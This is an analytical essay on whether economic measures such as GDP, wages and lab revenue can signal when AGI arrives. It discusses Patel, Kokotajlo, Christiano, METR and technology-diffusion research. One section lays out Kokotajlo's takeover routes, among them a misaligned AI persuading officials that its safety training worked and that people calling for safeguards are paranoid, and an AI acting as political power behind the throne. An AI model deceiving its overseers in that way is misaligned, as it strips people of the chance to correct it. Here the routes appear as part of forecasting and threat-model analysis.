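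For the fourth step, Patel writes that knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year and that the labs' revenue is "4 orders of magnitude off", or 10,000 times too small. This overstates the gap. In November 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company expected to end the year with annualised revenue above $20 billion. If wages came to $30 trillion, OpenAI's revenue alone was too small by a factor of about 1,500, which is three orders of magnitude. For the factor to be 10,000, knowledge workers would have to earn $200 trillion a year, about twice the world's economic output. The correction hardly affects the argument, because a thousandfold gap still needs explaining.

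### Would an AGI do the work, and would firms pay trillions for it?

The first step is true by definition if AGI means, as it does for Patel, an AI that could completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. It is less certain under a cognitive definition, which leaves out the know-how that a particular job requires. Patel's best reply is that people also start jobs without that know-how and then learn it, so an AI that could not do the same would not match a person's mind.

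A difficulty for the third step comes from Patel's own essay. He points out that people differ enormously in how much value they add, and that the best add a disproportionate share. Comparing a model with the median worker therefore exaggerates the model's worth. An AI that matched the median worker might then earn much less than the total wage bill, so a shortfall in revenue would not prove that it fell below the median.

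Prices also matter, because firms can pay much less for work than it is worth to them. Patel expects competition between the labs to stay fierce, and Nadella told Patel that the overbuilding of data centres would lower the price of computing. Suppose AI took over half of the work for which firms now pay $30 trillion in wages, and competition pushed the price down to 2% of the wages it replaced. Firms would then spend $300 billion a year on AI, a hundredth of the original wage bill, even though it was doing half of all knowledge work. The labs' revenue in late 2025 was still perhaps a tenth of that $300 billion, so low prices could explain much of the gap between revenue and wages but probably not all of it. Cheaper labour would also lead firms to buy more of it, as Nadella says happened with computing when it moved to the cloud.

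Perhaps firms could not have spent trillions, because the necessary data centres did not exist. Patel suggested to Nadella in February 2025 that computing capacity would be the main bottleneck if AI were about to make the world economy grow at 10%, and asked why Microsoft was not investing $800 billion instead of $80 billion. In July 2026 Microsoft was so short of capacity that it served its own Copilot assistant before its cloud customers, as Stanciuc reports. But this explanation conflicts with the previous one. If capacity were scarce and each hour of computing could replace hours of skilled work, buyers would bid the price up towards the wages they saved. Low prices suggest either that capacity was not so scarce or, as Patel would say, that the models' work was worth far less than a person's.

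### Is an AGI as easy to take on as a new employee?

The comparison between adopting an AGI and hiring a person is the weakest part of the argument. When skilled immigrants fit in quickly, it is because the economy already has places for them. An immigrant accountant can sign an employment contract, be sued for negligence and lose a licence. Employers also know from long experience with people roughly which mistakes a qualified accountant will and won't make. None of this comes from the accountant's intelligence, so an AI could be just as intelligent and still lack it. Even for people, integration is often slow. Many foreign-trained doctors spend years getting permission to practise, although they were no less skilled when they arrived.

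The number of workers also matters. A country that takes in skilled immigrants equal to 1% of its workforce in a year can put most of them into existing jobs. The AI labour Patel has in mind would be equivalent to a large part of the workforce, and firms could not absorb that much by filling vacancies. They would have to decide what to do with their current employees and who would check the AI's work.

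When Patel asked Nadella how fast firms would deploy working agents, Nadella said deployment would be "a real challenge" because firms would have to change their processes. He compared it to how a multinational company prepared its forecasts before PCs, email and spreadsheets. Faxes went around, somebody wrote a memo from them and people entered numbers. To benefit from the new tools, a company had to change how it made its forecasts, which was harder than buying PCs.

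Byrnes and Patel have a good reply. An AGI could do much of the reorganising itself, as a capable new manager would. Firms also hire remote contractors without redesigning anything, and to a client, a contractor who works only through email and shared documents is much like an AI agent. Some immigrants start companies instead of waiting for an employer, and an AGI might do the same and take customers from firms that were slow to adopt it. Somebody would still have to provide the capital and be legally responsible, but many investors would gladly do both for an AI that could reliably run a profitable company.

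That reply depends on the AI having the full range of a person's abilities, including those of an entrepreneur. It does not apply to a system that can do 90% of desk jobs but needs people to set up its tools, check its work and deal with its mistakes. Such a system might take years to spread, yet need only a small improvement to work without this help. The comparison is therefore least convincing for systems just short of AGI, which matter most to a forecaster trying to judge how close AGI is.

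Slow adoption and missing capability can also be hard to tell apart. Patel describes a dinner at which a biologist said she had to decide whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that image classification was a textbook problem and that a model would be easy to train. Patel thought this missed the point, because a lab has many small tasks like this, each depending on how that lab prepares its slides, and no one would build a training pipeline for every one. The AI researcher could still say that the lab had not adopted existing technology, but Patel would say that an AI lacks a human ability if it needs a training pipeline where a person needs only an explanation.

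The best way to distinguish the models' limits from obstacles to adoption is to look at users who face few such obstacles. Patel, a podcaster, runs a small business with no compliance department and badly wanted the tools to work, but in June 2025 he still hired a person to do the job. His experience is better evidence of the models' abilities than worldwide revenue is, because little except the models could have been holding him back. However, it is only one person's experience with the models of that year.

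### Moving the goalposts

People who expect AGI soon often accuse sceptics of raising the standard each time a model meets it. Patel accepts that the accusation is often fair but thinks raising the standard is sometimes justified. If someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he writes, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work. Researchers have since solved the problems he once thought remained, such as general understanding and reasoning, but firms still employ knowledge workers to do nearly everything they did before. He concludes that there was more to intelligence and work than he had realised. He expects to raise the standard again in 2030, when he imagines the labs earning hundreds of billions of dollars while their models still lack some further ability.

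Patel's revision is reasonable as long as his target stays the same. His target is the automation of 95% of knowledge-work jobs, and he has changed only his opinion about which abilities would be enough to reach it.

But Patel also writes that the labs' failure to earn trillions "clearly reveals" that his earlier definition of AGI was too narrow. That follows only if firms would quickly have bought an AI that met the earlier definition, so it relies on the same doubtful comparison with hiring. Someone who always reasoned this way could never discover that a capable system was spreading slowly, because any shortfall in revenue would count as proof of another missing ability. Naming the missing ability and testing for it separately avoids this problem. Patel does name one, learning on the job, and Yao's example of the 500 bugs suggests testing for it by giving a model a long series of related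 tasks and checking whether it does better on the later ones.

### From "not yet" to "not soon"

Even if every step of Patel's argument is sound, it shows only that today's models are not AGI, and most people who expected AGI within a few years already agreed with that in December 2025. To conclude that AGI is far off, Patel would also need to show that the missing abilities will take a long time to develop, which a revenue gap on a single date cannot do. A large gap need not take long to close. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026*, a summary of an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports that Anthropic's revenue was at one point in 2026 growing at an annualised rate of 8,400%. That rate would close a thousandfold gap in about 19 months, though it could not last, since it would carry the company's revenue past world GDP in 2028.

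In December 2025, Patel thought AI might need another five to ten years to learn on the job as well as people do, and he expected AGI within "the next decade or two". He found it very implausible that labs could get there sooner by automating AI research and leaving the automated researchers to work out how to make AI learn as people do. People had been struggling with that problem for most of a century, and he did not see how an AI without a child's ability to learn would solve it.

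He has since changed his mind about the shortcut. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on November 13, Patel (2026) expects AI that is at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. His main reason is that AI solved famous mathematics problems without the abilities he had thought essential. He now argues that AI research suits such systems even better, because researchers can measure directly whether a new method makes training more efficient and don't need a beautiful theory of why it works. He also cites METR, which spent three months at Anthropic and found that the company's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, with most of the acceleration probably due to its use of AI. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up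 from under 1% in February.

None of this evidence concerns GDP, wages or what customers spend. Patel has not withdrawn what he said about the models' usefulness, either. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) maintained that AI is still worse than people at almost everything and that it is less productive because it learns poorly. He said the latest models can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor".

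His two positions are consistent, because one is about what AI can do now and the other is about how fast it will improve. In June 2025 he gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032, using a video editor as his example. If his new forecast is right, that ability will probably arrive sooner, after a burst of progress in AI research that he would have had no reason to expect from his video editing. If automated research needs the kind of learning that models still lack, his earlier timetable will look more plausible. He could not have worked out which forecast to believe from how much firms were spending on AI in December 2025.

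## Why might AGI arrive before GDP or wages change?

When Patel brought his forecast forward in November 2026, he cited mathematics and AI research, not GDP or wages. Six years earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk and now at the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, had argued that forecasters should look past GDP. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo (2020) called economic growth "overrated" as a guide to when advanced AI will arrive.

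Kokotajlo cares most about the date of the "point of no return", after which people have lost most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. He expects this loss to be gradual and thinks it could happen years before AI visibly takes control of anything. The point of no return could come before AGI, if weaker systems do the damage, or after it. But if it can come before growth rises, people who wait for growth before they worry may wait too long.

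Kokotajlo was answering several common arguments. One was that transformative AI must be more than five years away, because otherwise AI would already be adding to growth. Another was that anyone who gave even odds of transformative AI by 2032 should give nearly even odds of 8% world growth by 2025. World growth in 2025 was far below 8%, so anyone who accepted that second argument should now consider transformative AI by 2032 unlikely.

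He also objected to forecasting AI by extending the long-run trend in world GDP. He compared this to predicting how much fossil fuel people will burn by extending the trend in global temperature, which is an effect of burning it.

### One cause, two delays

On Kokotajlo's account, faster growth would be an effect of better AI. Fusion power or space mining could in principle also speed up the world economy, but he doubted they would within twenty years. A point of no return caused by AI would be another effect of better AI. Each effect requires certain abilities and takes some time to follow once those abilities exist.

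Suppose AI gains the abilities that could speed up growth in 2028, and firms need six years to put them to wide use. Suppose it gains the abilities needed for decisive political influence in 2030, and these take only a year to have their effect. The point of no return then comes in 2031 and faster growth in 2034, even though the economically useful abilities came first. If firms needed only two years, faster growth would come first, in 2030. Kokotajlo argues that anyone who expects the two to come together has to show that the abilities are closely related and that the delays are similar. He accepts that growth could speed up at the same time as the point of no return or years before it.

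His standard for faster growth is high. In a comment he gave the example of 9% a year or more, about three times the usual world rate. Growth could double to 6%, a rate the world has rarely reached, and still not meet his standard. His claim therefore allows for AI to have economic effects that any economist would notice.

### How control could be lost first

Kokotajlo lists nine ways in which the point of no return could come before economic growth speeds up. Several depend on price, since new abilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. In one scenario, a government and a technology company take over a country's main computing centres and build a human-level AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. At $20 million for a working year of 2,000 hours, it would be too expensive to replace bookkeepers or lower their wages. A political faction might still find it cheap. Kokotajlo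 imagines an AI acting as the power behind the throne at a cost of $1 million a day, which is about 0.001% of US GDP over a year. Such a system could be AGI under a cognitive definition without meeting Cotra's definition of transformative AI, because it would have so few profitable uses.

Political influence may also work faster than factories are built. Cortés, for example, conquered Mexico in two years. To speed up the whole world economy, companies would have to design new products and robots, test them, build plants to make them, and compete with established firms. Regulation could add to the delay. Kokotajlo credits the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky with suggesting that it might keep AI from transforming the economy until the AI is powerful enough to get around the rules.

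If an AI had aims of its own and its developers' method for making it safe had failed, it might only need to persuade officials that the method had worked and that people asking for more safeguards were paranoid. It might not need to conquer anything. Many respected people would probably be making the same argument already. A company that dismissed the risks could also use its latest models to win that argument, even if the models had no aims of their own.

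A third possibility is that the best technology never reaches the market. Kokotajlo imagined a kind of cold war in which rival powers kept most of the world's best AI research to themselves, so that technology capable of speeding up growth would exist but nobody would sell it.

AI could also improve faster than firms adopt it. If a new generation arrives every year and firms take five years to adopt one fully, laboratories will have the sixth generation by the time the first has its full effect on GDP. Any later generation might be dangerous soon after it is built. In some scenarios, economic effects stay muted until AI research is automated, for much the same reason.

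The rest of the list includes a sudden jump in ability, persuasion tools that damage public debate, and catastrophes that are easier to cause than growth. Kokotajlo points out that the more routes there are, the more likely it is that at least one of them happens. However, several of them assume that it will be easier for AI to influence a few powerful people than to do a large share of ordinary work, and those routes would all fail if that assumption is wrong.

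### Christiano's definition of slow takeoff

The best-known idea Kokotajlo criticizes is AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from having little influence on the world to having an overwhelming amount. According to AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries. Christiano instead calls it slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

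Christiano expected a slow takeoff because he thought weaker AI systems would "already have radically transformed the world" before anyone built a powerful AGI (*Arguments about fast takeoff*). "Slow" is misleading here, because an economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, far faster than the world economy ever has.

Even a takeoff that is slow in this sense might give little warning. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives a simple example in which AI can substitute perfectly for human workers and AI output triples every year. The table below shows this example, with human output fixed at 100.

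| Year | AI output | Growth in total output over the year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | |
| 1 | 3.7 | 2.4% |
| 2 | 11 | 7% |
| 3 | 33 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 100% |

Total output nearly doubles between year 0 and year 4, and a little ordinary growth in human output would complete the doubling. Output then doubles again in year 5, so the takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition. Yet in four years AI goes from producing almost nothing to producing as much as all of humanity. In the first of those years it adds only 2.4% to output, which people could easily mistake for ordinary economic growth.

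Kokotajlo objects that Christiano's definition leaves out what people want to know about a takeoff. He would call a takeoff slow to the extent that smaller failures give warning before a catastrophe, people take the risk seriously, many different projects and kinds of AI are involved, and the world has already become strange. In his example, the $10,000-an-hour AGI quickly outmanoeuvres the people who might have stopped it, but it is so expensive that output doubles over four years before it doubles in one. This takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition but not by Kokotajlo's, because people had little chance to respond.

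Kokotajlo also describes the reverse case, in which profitable AI products alarm everyone for years while firms are still adopting them, and GDP growth then goes from 3% to 300% without stopping at 30%. That takeoff is fast by Christiano's definition, but people would have had plenty of warning. Kokotajlo accepts that his own definition is imprecise. Two people could easily disagree about whether the world had become strange enough to meet it, whereas they could look up world GDP.

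Christiano's forecasts are now hard to reconcile with his definition. He once put the chance of a fast takeoff at about 30%. In November 2026 he told Patel there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if the laboratories did not slow down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). World output has been growing at about 3% a year, so it will not have doubled over any four-year period by then. If superintelligence arrived that soon and output doubled in the following year, the takeoff would be fast. It could still count as slow if output first took four years to double, but then superintelligence would have come before the growth, as Kokotajlo said it might.

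### Conquest before growth

Kokotajlo cites the European empires as a historical precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, dominated the oceans, and controlled or pushed around many coastal kingdoms in Africa and Asia. On the long-run estimates he used, world GDP was still following the trend it had been on since antiquity, and growth did not pick up much until around 1850. He thinks that by 1700 people outside Europe could do little to stop its dominance, so their point of no return came before the growth.

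He warns against relying heavily on this. Other historical cases might fit AI as well or better, and he is not sure what in history would correspond to an AI that turned against its makers.

One reader objected that growth in Europe was already unusual by 1700, so observers who watched the leading countries would have had some warning. Britain's population had been growing by about 0.14% a year. At that rate, a population would have become about 4,000 times larger between 5000 BC and AD 1000, whereas common estimates for the world over that period are closer to 50 times. The reader compared this to US output doubling in 15 years and then again in 7, with events becoming strange during the second doubling.

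Kokotajlo agreed that growth in the most advanced countries was a better measure than world growth, and said the case supported him less than he had thought. This weakens the precedent, but not the argument about delays, which did not depend on it. It also suggests looking first for early economic signs of AGI in the places that use AI most.

### Three objections and Christiano's reply

Another version of the essay, Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, answers three objections. One is that every measure is an imperfect guide to the point of no return, but GDP is at least concrete. Kokotajlo replies that he cares more about defining the right thing than about defining it precisely, and that better measures probably exist.

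Another objection is that AI would surely have major commercial uses before the point of no return, so their absence is some evidence against short timelines. The objector suggests watching the value of AI companies instead of GDP. Kokotajlo rejects world GDP, the slowest economic measure, but concedes that the market value of the leading AI projects is a "significantly better proxy." This is a large concession because market value is also economic evidence, since it depends on what investors expect customers to pay.

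The last objection is that AI can be useful in many more ways than it can be catastrophic, so it should produce some growth before it causes a catastrophe. Kokotajlo supposes that AI would have to automate perhaps 30% of human tasks to speed up world growth. He replies that by then it could probably also cause at least one kind of point of no return.

This reply works for Kokotajlo's 9% standard but not for smaller effects. If every task contributes equally and workers move easily to the remaining ones, automating 30% of tasks raises output by about 43%, or just over 9% a year if it takes four years. Automating only 10% would raise output by about 11%, which over four years would add 2.7 percentage points to annual growth and nearly double the world's usual rate. Kokotajlo has to rely on the delay between what AI can do and what firms use it for to explain why even this increase might not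 appear before AGI.

Christiano disputed that delay. According to Kokotajlo's later review of the essay, Christiano still expected growth to speed up before the point of no return, because AI products would take much less time to develop than past products. Companies could then deploy a system and speed up the economy in the months or years before a much better one existed. Kokotajlo found this helpful but did not change his mind. Whether AGI arrives before GDP or wages change depends on how quickly firms adopt AI compared with how quickly laboratories improve it, and that improvement sped up in 2026.

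Matthew Barnett, another commenter, thought Kokotajlo could have gone further. He quoted a growth textbook by Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, which explains that major technologies such as the steam engine and the computer can at first reduce output while businesses restructure. If AI follows that pattern, productivity could fall while AI's abilities are growing fastest.

### AI that stays inside the laboratory

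Companies already practice a milder form of the hoarding that Kokotajlo imagined between superpowers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Mind the Gaps* (2026) describes a widening gap between the models the public can use and the most advanced ones, which are "closely guarded inside private frontier labs". The labs use these models for their own research.

The best evidence of the effect is the METR study that Patel cited, which found that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on released and unreleased models. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Its estimate of the overall speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included.

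Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

If the estimate is right, AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve because companies use more computing power to train them and because researchers find better methods. If training compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to become about nine times as productive for methods to improve three times as fast. After allowing for good ideas getting harder to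 find, Cotra estimates that labour must become roughly ten times as productive, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times.

If AI made a laboratory's 2,000 researchers ten times as productive, the change would not be visible in national statistics. If the gain is worth as much as hiring 18,000 more people, it is equivalent to adding about 0.01% to the US workforce.

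Anthropic's acceleration has other possible explanations. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread the blogger nostalgebraist began in 2024, points out that the pace of OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in 2024, around the time it introduced models trained to reason. Coding agents were too weak then to have caused this, and Anthropic's doubling may be the same improvement arriving a year later. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) suggests that more computing power for experiments is a likely cause. These objections concern how much AI has contributed, and the redacted evidence would probably help to settle them.

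The AI Futures Project nevertheless moved its forecasts sharply because of METR's study. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the forecasters expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. At roughly that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The forecasters put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. They now infer a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone. Less than three months earlier, the chance of that speed-up was below 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model.

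They call METR's study the biggest source of the change. Their other methods extend trends in how good AI is at choosing experiments, how much faster Anthropic's staff say they work, and how much of the company's research is automated. None of the methods uses GDP, productivity or wages, as one would expect from the 2020 essay by Kokotajlo, who is a co-author.

### Two theorems that GDP could not register

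AI's mathematical results in 2026 show how far capability can advance without affecting economic output. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, showing that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. In November, Claude and Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

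Neither theorem has a price. National accountants value a company's in-house research at cost, so they would record the same amount whether the agents had solved the problem or failed. If each of OpenAI's agents cost $10 an hour, the Navier–Stokes run cost about $9 million, or 0.00003% of US GDP. People may build something valuable with the methods, but that could take decades.

Theorem proving, however, is a narrow kind of work. Despite his new forecast, Patel calls it "totally wrong" to think that GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. The theorems are therefore not evidence that AGI has already arrived unnoticed.

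The reply is weaker against Kokotajlo, because his routes do not require AI that can do most jobs. They do require particular skills, such as persuasion or AI research. Producing a proof is poor evidence that an AI can persuade people, but it is better evidence that it can do AI research, where a computer can also measure many results directly.

Even in AI research, much of the work is messier than a proof. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that models can complete in practice inside OpenAI and Google with estimates extrapolated from benchmarks. At 80% success, the estimates are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Tadepalli adds that even fully automating AI research might not quickly produce AI that is good at everything, since companies may struggle to collect data on other kinds of work. METR's study does not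 address this step from automated AI research to broader abilities.

### What would count against a short timeline?

Kokotajlo's argument shows that flat economic growth does not rule out AGI. But it can also make a forecast impossible to disprove. A forecaster can cite rising growth as evidence that AI is working and explain flat growth by saying that firms have not caught up or that the best models are still inside the laboratories.

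Flat growth is only weak evidence against AGI being near if growth would be almost as likely to stay flat with AGI near as with AGI far away. But then some other evidence must be able to refute the forecast that AGI is near.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues do accept other observations as evidence. Their 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, made numerical predictions. When Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked them in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, they found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which would have delayed the scenario's final stage to between late 2027 and mid-2029. They later revised the figure to about 75%.

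METR's time horizons can also be evidence against fast progress. In August 2025, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that he had seen reasonable arguments for very rapid progress that year, which might have meant a 50% time horizon of eight hours by then, but that this had not happened (Greenblatt, 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*). Horizons were doubling about every 135 days, compared with a historical average of 210, so progress was faster than before but much slower than in that scenario.

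In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) used the leading AI company's revenue as one of three ways to forecast when AI would automate coding. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. They extended that trend to the revenue they would expect from a company that had just automated coding. They gave the most weight to how much AI speeds up programmers, because it is clearer how large a speedup would correspond to automated coding. They also caution that revenue depends on profit margins and on the share of its computing power a company uses to run models for customers.

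Patel asked Christiano in November why revenue growth was slowing if AI progress had doubled. Slower revenue growth should count against a short timeline, but it could also mean that laboratories were moving computing power from customers to research, which would bring AGI closer. Figures on how laboratories divide their computing power between the two would help show which explanation is right.

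Forecasts about AI research are harder to excuse when they fail. Kokotajlo told Patel that full automation of AI research was slightly more likely than not in 2027, but might instead come in 2028 or 2029 (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). He sees a greater than 50% chance that AI improving its own software will cause an explosion in AI abilities within about three years. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the chance at 10–20%. If laboratories still depend on human researchers at the end of 2029, Kokotajlo will have been wrong about automation, regardless of what has happened to GDP. He could make his view of the economy testable too by stating the longest delay he would accept between automated research and 9% growth.

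## How long could slow adoption hide a capable system?

Electricity took far longer to spread than the six years Kokotajlo's example gave firms to put a new ability to wide use. Electric light bulbs were available by 1879, and generating stations were running in New York and London by 1881, according to an article on the History News Network. But around 1900 only 3% of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery. *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* takes these figures from a 1990 article by the economist Paul David, who thought the history of electricity could explain why computers had not yet raised productivity.

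### Why factories took forty years

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned overhead shafts, and leather belts carried the power from the shafts to each machine. The factory had several floors stacked around the engine, and all the belts ran at the same speed. When electric motors became available, owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large motor and changed nothing else, as *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* describes. The factory then worked much as it had before.

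The large gains from electricity came when factory owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, on a single floor, and switch off the ones nobody was using. Few owners would pull down a working factory to do this, so many waited until the old one wore out. Electric motors reached half of factory power only in about 1920, roughly forty years after the first power stations.

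David pointed out that people in 1990 were about as far from the first microprocessors as people in 1900 had been from the first power stations. On that comparison, Solow's complaint about computers in 1987 was to be expected, and US productivity growth did pick up in the mid-1990s. The comparison is much less useful for dating the effects of AI, because the answer depends on which invention you count from. Forty years from the image-recognition breakthrough of 2012 is 2052, while forty years from the release of ChatGPT is 2062. Messer (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, predicts a much shorter wait. He expects AI to appear in the productivity data after five to eight years, compared with fifteen for computers, because each technology has spread faster than the last. Counted from ChatGPT, that would be between late 2027 and late 2030. Messer founded a company that sells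 AI to businesses, so he has an interest in predicting a short wait.

Electricity spread slowly partly because early motors were poor and power was expensive, and engineers spent decades making motors better and power cheaper. A factory owner who turned down an electric motor in 1885 may have been right to do so. An AGI could already do the work, so only the delay that came from rebuilding factories is a fair guide to how long an AGI would take to spread.

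### What economists have measured

Electricity might also be an unusual case. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention, with shorter lags for newer technologies. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extended this work to 31 technologies, including mobile networks and solar power. It found an average lag of 41 years, but the lag falls from 49 years for electricity to 14 for personal computers, 6 for the internet and 2 for 4G mobile networks.

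Neither the long averages nor the short recent figures transfer easily to AI in the United States. Advanced economies make up less than a quarter of Fink and colleagues' data, and they typically adopted technologies decades before the world average. The lag also measures how long a technology took to arrive in a country, whereas the economic test depends on how long it takes to change national totals. The 4G figure especially makes adoption look faster than it was, because the researchers counted everyone within range of a network, whether or not they owned a phone that could use it. A telephone company can cover a whole city by building masts, without anyone there changing how they work.

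A technology can arrive quickly and still have little effect for a long time. The internet took about six years to arrive, but Fink and colleagues' estimates imply that developing countries then used it only 44% as intensively as advanced ones. Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, also found that over two centuries poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they got new technologies, but falling behind in how much they used them.

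### Many users, few hours

Americans' use of AI looks similar so far. Carollo and colleagues found that consumers and firms were adopting it rapidly by mid-2026, but that most firms used it lightly or not at all. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, gives somewhat older figures. About 40% of US adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of all work hours. If AI made people 25% more productive in those hours, total output would rise once, by 0.1–0.9%. Messer quotes an estimate that companies spent $30–40 billion on generative AI in 2025, about 0.1% of US GDP.

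People also leave much of AI's capability unused. In 2025, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users used its "thinking" models on a given day, according to an essay published by O'Reilly, although those models did best on hard problems. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) reports that use of the thinking models rose dramatically after OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose the model for the user. This happened even though users had not learned anything new. Some of what looks like slow adoption may therefore end very quickly, although a simpler interface would do little for a firm that has to reorganise its accounts department.

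In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, a talk to fellow historians, the historian of technology Lee Vinsel (2026) said that people are taking up generative AI in the most normal way imaginable. That is a fair description of the present, but today's systems are not AGI, and an AGI might spread differently.

### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation can make productivity figures understate how well the economy is doing. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) modelled this effect in *The Productivity J-Curve*.

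Take a bookkeeping firm with 100 employees that sells $10 million of services a year. It decides to use AI, and for a year ten employees do nothing but write new procedures and train their colleagues. The other ninety sell $9 million of services, so measured output per worker falls by 10%.

If the ten had spent the year building a $1 million machine for the firm, statisticians would have counted the machine as investment, which is part of GDP, and productivity would have stayed the same. The new procedures are also an asset that will benefit the firm for years. But nobody sold them, and most spending of this kind counts as a running cost in the national accounts.

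The next year, all 100 employees return to serving clients, and the new procedures help them sell $11 million of services. Measured productivity jumps by 22%, from $90,000 per worker to $110,000, although the firm is only 10% more productive than it was at the start. Measured total factor productivity growth is also too high, because statisticians did not count the procedures as an asset and so cannot attribute the extra sales to them. A graph of measured productivity dips and then climbs steeply, roughly like a J.

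Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the model to US data and found a large effect for software and a smaller one for computer hardware. They estimated that total factor productivity was 11.3% higher than the official figures at the end of 2004 and 15.9% higher at the end of 2017, so the official figures understated growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year over those thirteen years. In 2018 they judged the effect of AI to be small but growing. Messer also cites a 2025 working paper from the US Census Bureau that found a J-curve among early industrial users of AI.

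An error of 0.3 points a year could easily hide the early gains from a technology like the spreadsheet, but not explosive economic growth. For a year of 10% growth to look like no growth, firms would have to increase their unrecorded investment that year by about 10% of GDP, or $3 trillion in the United States.

The J-curve also makes it hard to learn from early data. A firm building valuable new procedures shows the same dip as a firm wasting its employees' time on AI, and only the later rise distinguishes them.

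### AI as a normal technology

The most influential case that AI will spread slowly comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. The essay separates the invention of better AI methods from the development of products, people's decisions to use them, and the wider changes in work and law that follow. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that each stage has its own speed limit, and expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the word "normal" doesn't imply a minor effect.

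Basis Point Insight's *Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the essay, notes that AI spreads slowly where mistakes are dangerous, and that many systems in use still rely on decades-old statistical tools. Adoption also takes time because workers have to learn what a product is good for, and developers discover many of its faults only after customers start using it. Institutions can be slower still. The authors' *Guide* gives the example of air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology even though everyone can see how much harm the delay does.

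In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody would have reason to act differently if a company announced that it had built AGI. The atomic bomb clearly worked and affected the war immediately, but they argue that AGI would have no obvious threshold and no immediate effect. They also think it is hard to separate capability from impact in the way forecasters would like. For example, an AI cannot do a medical researcher's job, however intelligent it is, unless people allow it to run experiments on patients.

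Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to be slow even if capabilities advance rapidly, so they don't treat flat GDP as evidence that AI has stopped improving. When readers adopted their position after a disappointing GPT-5, Narayanan and Kapoor told them they had misunderstood it. Unlike Kokotajlo, they see the delay as time to adapt.

They have since qualified the argument. In 2025 they did not expect AI that improves itself to lead to superintelligence, because laws and organisations would still limit what people could build and use. In July 2026, Narayanan wrote in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for example through AI improving itself. He still maintained that nothing a company achieves in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work.

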